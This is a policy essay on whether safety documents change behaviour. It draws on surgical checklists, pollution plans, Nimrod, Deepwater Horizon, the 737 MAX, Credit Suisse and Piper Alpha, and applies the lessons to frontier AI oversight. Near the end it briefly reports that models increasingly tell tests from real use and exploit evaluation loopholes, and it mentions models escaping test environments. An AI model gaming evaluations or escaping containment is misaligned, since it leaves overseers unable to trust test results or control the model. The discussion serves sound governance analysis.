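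A fall of nearly half is surprisingly large for a one-page document. The study had no comparison hospitals, so something else may have improved at the same time, and staff who knew that researchers were recording results may have taken more care. There were also only about 56 deaths before and 32 after. The fall was clearest in the four poorer hospitals, where the death rate went from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four richer ones it went from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

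Ontario then tried surgical checklists on a much larger scale by requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Nearly all of them said they used it in almost every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted risk of death was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

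Lucian Leape, a doctor known for his work on medical error, suggested in an editorial published with the Ontario study that hospitals had not really used the checklist. Staff can tick every box without talking to one another, but the benefit comes from the conversation and the checks. If he was right, Ontario is a case of policy–practice decoupling that the compliance figures did not show. The eight hospitals in the earlier study had local teams who introduced the checklist and trained staff to use it. Even there, staff carried out all six safety measures that the researchers tracked for only 57% of patients, up from 34%, which makes Ontario's reports of near-total compliance look suspicious.

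Another explanation is that the checklist had less to add in Ontario because hospitals there were already fairly safe and probably did many of its checks routinely, much like the richer hospitals in the first study. That would be closer to means–ends decoupling, because staff could have used the checklist properly without preventing many deaths. Better training would help if staff were only ticking boxes, but would achieve little if the checks were already routine.

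Defenders of the checklist also replied that three months was too short for habits to change. The Ontario result doesn't rule out a useful effect. Its margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, and a 20% reduction across a whole province would save many lives. But the result does make a fall of nearly half very unlikely.

These replies are better arguments for the checklist than for requiring it. If box-ticking tends to follow when a government requires 101 hospitals to use a checklist, it is part of the requirement's effect. The eight-hospital study comes closer to showing what a checklist can do when a motivated team introduces it, so a lawmaker deciding whether to mandate one should probably give more weight to the Ontario results.

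### Where the documents worked

Outside checking fits the programmes' results somewhat better than compulsory adoption does. Compulsory and voluntary programmes both had mixed results. Compulsory plans seem to have reduced pollution but had no clear effect on surgical deaths, and among voluntary schemes, ISO 14001 succeeded but Responsible Care failed.

| Document | Adoption | Who checked | Result |
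|---|---|---|---|
| State pollution-prevention plans | Required by law | Varied by state; in Massachusetts a state-authorised planner had to certify the plan | Larger cuts in toxic releases |
| HACCP plans for meat | Required by law | Government inspectors in every plant, plus tests for bacteria | Less *Salmonella*, though other measures began too |
| Responsible Care, original version | Condition of joining a trade association | The companies themselves | No faster improvement |
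| ISO 14001 | Voluntary | Outside auditors | Better compliance with regulations |
| Surgical checklist, eight hospitals | Introduced as part of a study | Researchers' data collectors | Deaths fell by nearly half |
| Surgical checklist, Ontario | Required by the province | Hospitals reported their own use | No significant change |

Both disappointing results come from programmes in which organisations reported on themselves. With six cases that differ in almost every other way, this pattern is only suggestive, though it agrees with what Short and Toffel found about surveillance. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, drew a similar lesson from consumer products and energy in setting out California's "trust but verify" approach.

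Checking a plan is only useful if the inspector can recognise a bad one. USDA inspectors were in every meat plant continuously, but they could judge only whether staff were following the plan. Few people in the department had the expertise to judge whether the plan was good, and two of its largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The FDA visited fish processors only once a year. On about half the visits, the production line the agency had picked wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Outside auditors can fill some of these gaps, but Coglianese and Lazer warn that auditors have a reason to be lenient if the firms they inspect choose and pay them.

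Managers' attitudes seem to matter at least as much. Robert Kagan and his colleagues studied pulp and paper mills in four countries and classified their managers, from "true believers" who looked for ways to do more than the law required to "environmental laggards" who resisted doing even what it required. The true believers' mills polluted less. This complicates every study of voluntary management systems, because a committed manager is likely both to install one and to cut pollution. One participant at the Harvard conference called such systems "an epiphenomenon", a by-product of the commitment that actually reduces pollution.

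Formal systems may also matter, because a well-meaning manager may not know where the pollution comes from until such a system requires someone to measure it. Bennear's result supports this view. The state laws required both willing and unwilling managers to plan, which should have achieved very little if only attitude mattered.

Several participants doubted that planning alone would bring about expensive changes, such as new equipment or a different business strategy. If planning uncovers a leaking valve that is costing a firm money, the firm will repair it. It's much less likely to rebuild a profitable production line because planning showed the line to be dangerous. The participants thought the government would have to require a particular technology or set a strict limit on the harm to bring about that kind of change.

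The planning also takes time and money. One participant guessed that the paperwork for a single federal rule on chemical accidents took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. Large multinational companies usually have the staff to do it properly, but small firms may not.

*Compliance Management Systems* (2021), a newer review by Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, looks beyond environmental regulation to the formal systems that firms use to track their legal duties. They describe these systems as checklist-like processes, now also common in finance, health care and aviation. They found that firms with certain kinds of system break the law less often and manage risk better, but the effects are modest. A checklist cannot supply the managers' attitudes, culture and information technology that compliance in a large organisation also depends on.

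Most of these studies were possible only because the outcomes they measured were common enough to count. Plants release chemicals every year, and some surgical patients die every month. A document meant to prevent a rare disaster can't easily be tested this way, because years without a disaster may be due to good procedures or to luck. Much of the evidence about such documents comes from inquiries after something has gone wrong.

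## What accident and failure inquiries found about safety documents

An official inquiry can follow a single document from the people who wrote it to the people who were supposed to use it, which statistical studies rarely do. Investigators can demand internal emails, interview staff and compare the text with what happened. But they start from a failure, so they can't tell how often similar documents work. Hindsight is also a problem, because a hazard the document left out looks obvious once it has killed someone.

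Four well-documented failures come from military aviation, oil drilling, airliner design and banking. Britain's offshore oil platforms offer a more favourable case.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that something is safe enough to operate. The British Ministry of Defence had one for the Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown for decades. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

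The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the safety case, and the ministry's own Nimrod team wrote the third. The ministry also paid for BAE's work and accepted the finished case. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The case presented the fleet as acceptably safe, and crews continued refuelling in mid-air.

Fuel probably overflowed from a tank during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe, according to *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the safety consultancy Risktec's summary of the official review. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 contributed, and earlier incidents had given some warning.

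Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. That claim is strong but believable, because a careful inspection could have found a hot duct close to fuel. The review also found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to the ministry when it presented its work as finished.

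The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, so lack of time doesn't explain the result. The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe a safety case's conclusion have little reason to look hard for evidence against it. In a rail inquiry, the judge Lord Cullen said that safety cases should be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", as cited in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

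An AI developer that has released ten models without a disaster could reason the same way about the eleventh, especially if it reuses the safeguards and most of the safety document's text from the last release.

The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave particularly welcomed a new approach to safety cases and a new independent airworthiness authority, which addressed the problem of the ministry approving its own work.

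### BP's oil-spill plan

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers as the crew finished drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate.

BP's June 2009 oil spill response plan covered all its operations in the Gulf, and the Minerals Management Service, then the federal offshore regulator, had approved it. In the plan, BP claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, about eight times the Macondo well's peak daily flow. The spill lasted 87 days, and skimming vessels collected only about 3% of the oil.

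BP's plan contained nothing on how to cope with a deep-water blowout, according to the campaign group PEER in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*. It listed walruses, sea lions and sea otters among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none of them live there. PEER had an interest in picking out the most embarrassing passages, but the commission also noted the error about the animals and traced it to text BP had copied from a federal agency's websites.

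The plan was meant to limit the damage from a spill, so it couldn't have prevented the explosion. It failed to limit the damage because BP's engineers had to work out how to cap a well about 1,500 metres under water while the oil was already escaping.

The regulator could have rejected the plan, but the commission found that it lacked the resources and technical expertise to oversee deep-water drilling properly. A witness at a U.S. Senate hearing criticised the regulator for not following up on how companies carried out the plans it had approved. The commission recommended that other federal agencies also review spill plans, and that the United States adopt something closer to Britain's offshore safety cases.

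### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions.

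*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of how the aircraft won approval. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so some readers may suspect a political slant, but the main findings rest on Boeing's emails, minutes and test records.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. It delegated much of the checking to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees allowed to act on the FAA's behalf. In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorized representatives agreed. Boeing also didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have attracted more scrutiny.

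Boeing had evidence that this was a mistake. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The company had no legal duty to share the result.

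In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and airline pilots then flew the aircraft without knowing the system existed.

The day before the first crash, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit of the same aircraft worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but not the step that had saved the flight, so the next crew didn't have that information. On their flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before they lost control.

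In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. One representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems behind both crashes, but didn't pass them on to the FAA. Within the FAA, managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

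Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. The committee largely accepted that this might be true, and treated it as evidence against the regulations, since two planes of a compliant design had crashed. The crashes also had other causes, and the committee noted allegations of poor maintenance at both airlines. But poor maintenance doesn't explain why one faulty sensor could trigger such a dangerous response, or why Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

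### The Credit Suisse plan that authorities did not use

Credit Suisse failed in March 2023 even though regulators had rated its crisis plans highly. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2023), concluded that the bank had lost the confidence of clients and investors because it implemented its strategy poorly and had repeated scandals and management errors. Months before the rescue, the bank had earned full marks for its resolution planning, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). FINMA had also approved the bank's recovery plan and called its Swiss emergency plan "effective", according to finews.asia's *Finma*.

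Resolution means managing a failing bank so that its vital services continue and its shareholders and creditors, not taxpayers, bear the losses. FINMA prepared the plan for Credit Suisse and worked through it with foreign regulators. The plan would have wiped out the shareholders, converted certain bonds into new shares and replaced the management. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the bank would have reopened on Monday 20 March with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, far above what regulators normally require.

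The plan was ready on the Sunday, but the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion Swiss francs instead of nothing. Holders of a riskier class of bond lost about 16 billion francs at face value, although creditors normally rank ahead of shareholders. The government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses beyond the first 5 billion, until UBS ended the agreement that August.

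The authorities feared that converting more than 50 billion francs of debt into shares, days after several American banks had failed, would spread the panic. The conversion would also have counted as a sale of securities under US law, and staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission thought it would be hard for a bank to prepare the required disclosures over a weekend. The authorities instead did something much closer to selling the whole bank to a competitor, an option the plan didn't include.

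The Swiss emergency plan wasn't a good alternative. It protected essential Swiss banking services in a separate subsidiary, but activating it would probably have bankrupted the parent bank, according to the law firm Homburger's *Deep Dive Parent Bank Resolution Planning* (2025). FINMA's "effective" rating of the plan therefore didn't mean that the wider group would survive.

The Financial Stability Board concluded that the international framework was sound because it had given the Swiss an alternative they could have carried out. The board wrote that framework, so it was partly judging its own work. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry also preferred the takeover to the alternatives, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Government handling of the CS crisis* (2024), but criticised the government for becoming more accommodating towards the big banks after 2015. An expert opinion that the inquiry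 relied on found no legal basis for public emergency lending to a bank in resolution. The government had to create one by emergency law.

The planning helped authorities prepare for the crisis. FINMA could value the bank within days, foreign regulators understood the options, and officials had already drafted the rules for emergency lending. But the planning was much weaker as a commitment, and creditors may now expect authorities to avoid imposing the planned losses in the next crisis too. A promise to pause AI development is weak in the same way if everyone expects the developer to decide, when the time comes, that pausing would do it too much harm. GovAI doubted that Anthropic would ever have acted on its old promise to pause.

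### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded on 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that a day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. The operator, Occidental, had a written permit system that should have prevented this, but staff habitually ignored parts of it. Government inspectors had visited the platform shortly before and missed the problem.

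Cullen recommended that the operator of every installation write a safety case and that a new regulator assess it. Regulations followed in 1992. The operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it controls them, and the installation can't operate until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts the case. The operator must then follow the procedures in the safety case. Later rules added independent checks on safety-critical equipment.

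The inquiry also led to better data on oil and gas leaks, which could ignite and cause another explosion. The HSE started a detailed database in late 1992. Major and significant leaks later fell well below their 1990s level, to 61 in 2008–09, then rose to 85 the following year. No fire or explosion on a British installation since Piper Alpha has killed a comparable number of people.

This improvement is encouraging, but it is hard to credit it to safety cases. The database began only months before the new regulations took effect, so there is no good record of earlier leaks. Operators had already spent heavily on measures such as emergency shutdown valves, and responsibility for safety had moved to the HSE. From 2000 the HSE also ran an inspection campaign aimed at leaks. Production was declining by then, which may have reduced leaks, while ageing equipment may have increased them.

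An accepted safety case also didn't guarantee good maintenance. Between 2004 and 2007 the HSE inspected nearly 100 installations, all of which needed an accepted safety case to operate, and found widespread weaknesses in the upkeep of safety-critical equipment. The inspections probably mattered as much as the documents, because they showed whether staff were following the safety cases.

### Five conditions applied to AI developers

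These cases suggest five conditions that help a safety document influence what people do.

| Condition | In the failures | UK offshore platforms | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator can refuse approval | Regulators could have refused BP and Boeing but approved both; the Ministry of Defence accepted a case it had partly written | No operation until the HSE accepts the case | No general approval before release; the EU can restrict a model afterwards |
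| The regulator has enough expertise | BP's regulator lacked it; FAA managers overruled their experts | Specialist inspectors | Mostly in the companies, and in public testing bodies that can't block a release |
| An independent party checks the document | The Nimrod's adviser didn't prevent a poor case; Boeing employees checked Boeing | Independent checks on critical equipment, as well as the HSE's assessment | Mostly at the company's discretion; Illinois audits start in 2028 |
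| Operating staff use the same document | The pilots' manual omitted MCAS; BP's plan had nothing on deep-water blowouts | Operators must follow the accepted case | Anthropic and OpenAI each have separate legal and voluntary documents |
| People report failures | Boeing's representatives didn't pass on test results; a Lion Air captain's log was incomplete | Operators report leaks that hurt nobody | Legal definitions leave out many serious incidents |

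Meeting most of the conditions isn't always enough. FINMA had the power to judge Credit Suisse's plans, plenty of expertise and foreign regulators to check its work, but the Swiss government still preferred another solution. The cases are few and were all chosen because their outcomes were already known, so the conditions are better used as questions to ask about a document than as a test to predict whether it will work.

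Frontier AI developers do worst on outside approval. An offshore platform operator has to persuade the HSE before production starts, whereas an AI developer decides for itself whether a model's risk is acceptable. Requiring approval could raise the standard for AI safety documents, but the BP and Boeing cases suggest that it would achieve little if the regulator couldn't tell a good document from a bad one.

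Governments have some AI expertise, but often not in the offices with legal power. The testing bodies that examined Claude Fable 5's safeguards couldn't block its launch, while the US Commerce Department could suspend the model. Giving an expert testing body a formal role in enforcement would address this better than a new filing requirement.

The Nimrod and Boeing cases also show that a checker can be independent in name only. The same could happen to evaluators paid by an AI company and to the company's own safety advisers. Checkers need protected access to the evidence and a way to report concerns outside the company.

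The closest AI parallel to Boeing leaving MCAS out of its manual is that Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyberattack threshold. The parallel is imperfect, because Anthropic tests for cyber capability and its staff clearly know about the danger, while Boeing's customers didn't know MCAS existed.

Reporting is probably the easiest condition to improve. Offshore operators report gas leaks that don't ignite because those leaks are evidence about the risk of an explosion. A model escaping a test environment without hurting anyone is also evidence of risk, but California's narrow definition of a reportable incident generally excludes it. Routine reports of such events would give regulators something to measure before a disaster.

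### Where the comparison breaks down

An oil platform can operate for decades with the same basic design, so a regulator has time to study its safety case. AI models change much faster. In banking, one large change can make an approved plan obsolete. After UBS took over Credit Suisse, FINMA suspended its annual approval of UBS's crisis plans because they had to be revised, according to FX News Group's *UBS’s recovery and emergency plans to be revised*. A frontier developer's safety documents may become outdated in a similar way several times a year.

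A regulator could approve a developer's general procedure instead of each model. That would be faster, but it would recreate the danger seen in the Nimrod case, where past success replaced fresh analysis. Requiring a new review only when a model gains a significant new ability might be a reasonable compromise, though someone would first have to detect it.

Test results are harder to rely on for AI than for aircraft. Boeing's simulator test gave a useful warning, but the company didn't pass it on. With AI, a test can mislead even when the company reports the results honestly. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A safety case for a model therefore has to include evidence that the tests are reliable.

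AI developers also have fewer accidents to learn from. Cullen's inquiry could draw on decades of experience with fires, valves and evacuations. For a harm such as an AI-assisted pandemic, developers have no past case from which to learn which safeguards would fail first. Smaller incidents can help them learn about loss of control, but less about rare attacks by people who try to stay hidden.

Finally, AI risk has no settled measure. Aviation regulators set targets for the probability of catastrophic failures, and the UK's Health and Safety Executive can count gas leaks. Meeting a numerical requirement doesn't guarantee safety. Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements on 15 March 2023 and was no longer viable four days later. But a regulator can use such measures as a starting point for an objection. To refuse a release, an AI regulator would have to rely largely on its own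 judgement and defend it against a company with far more information about the model.
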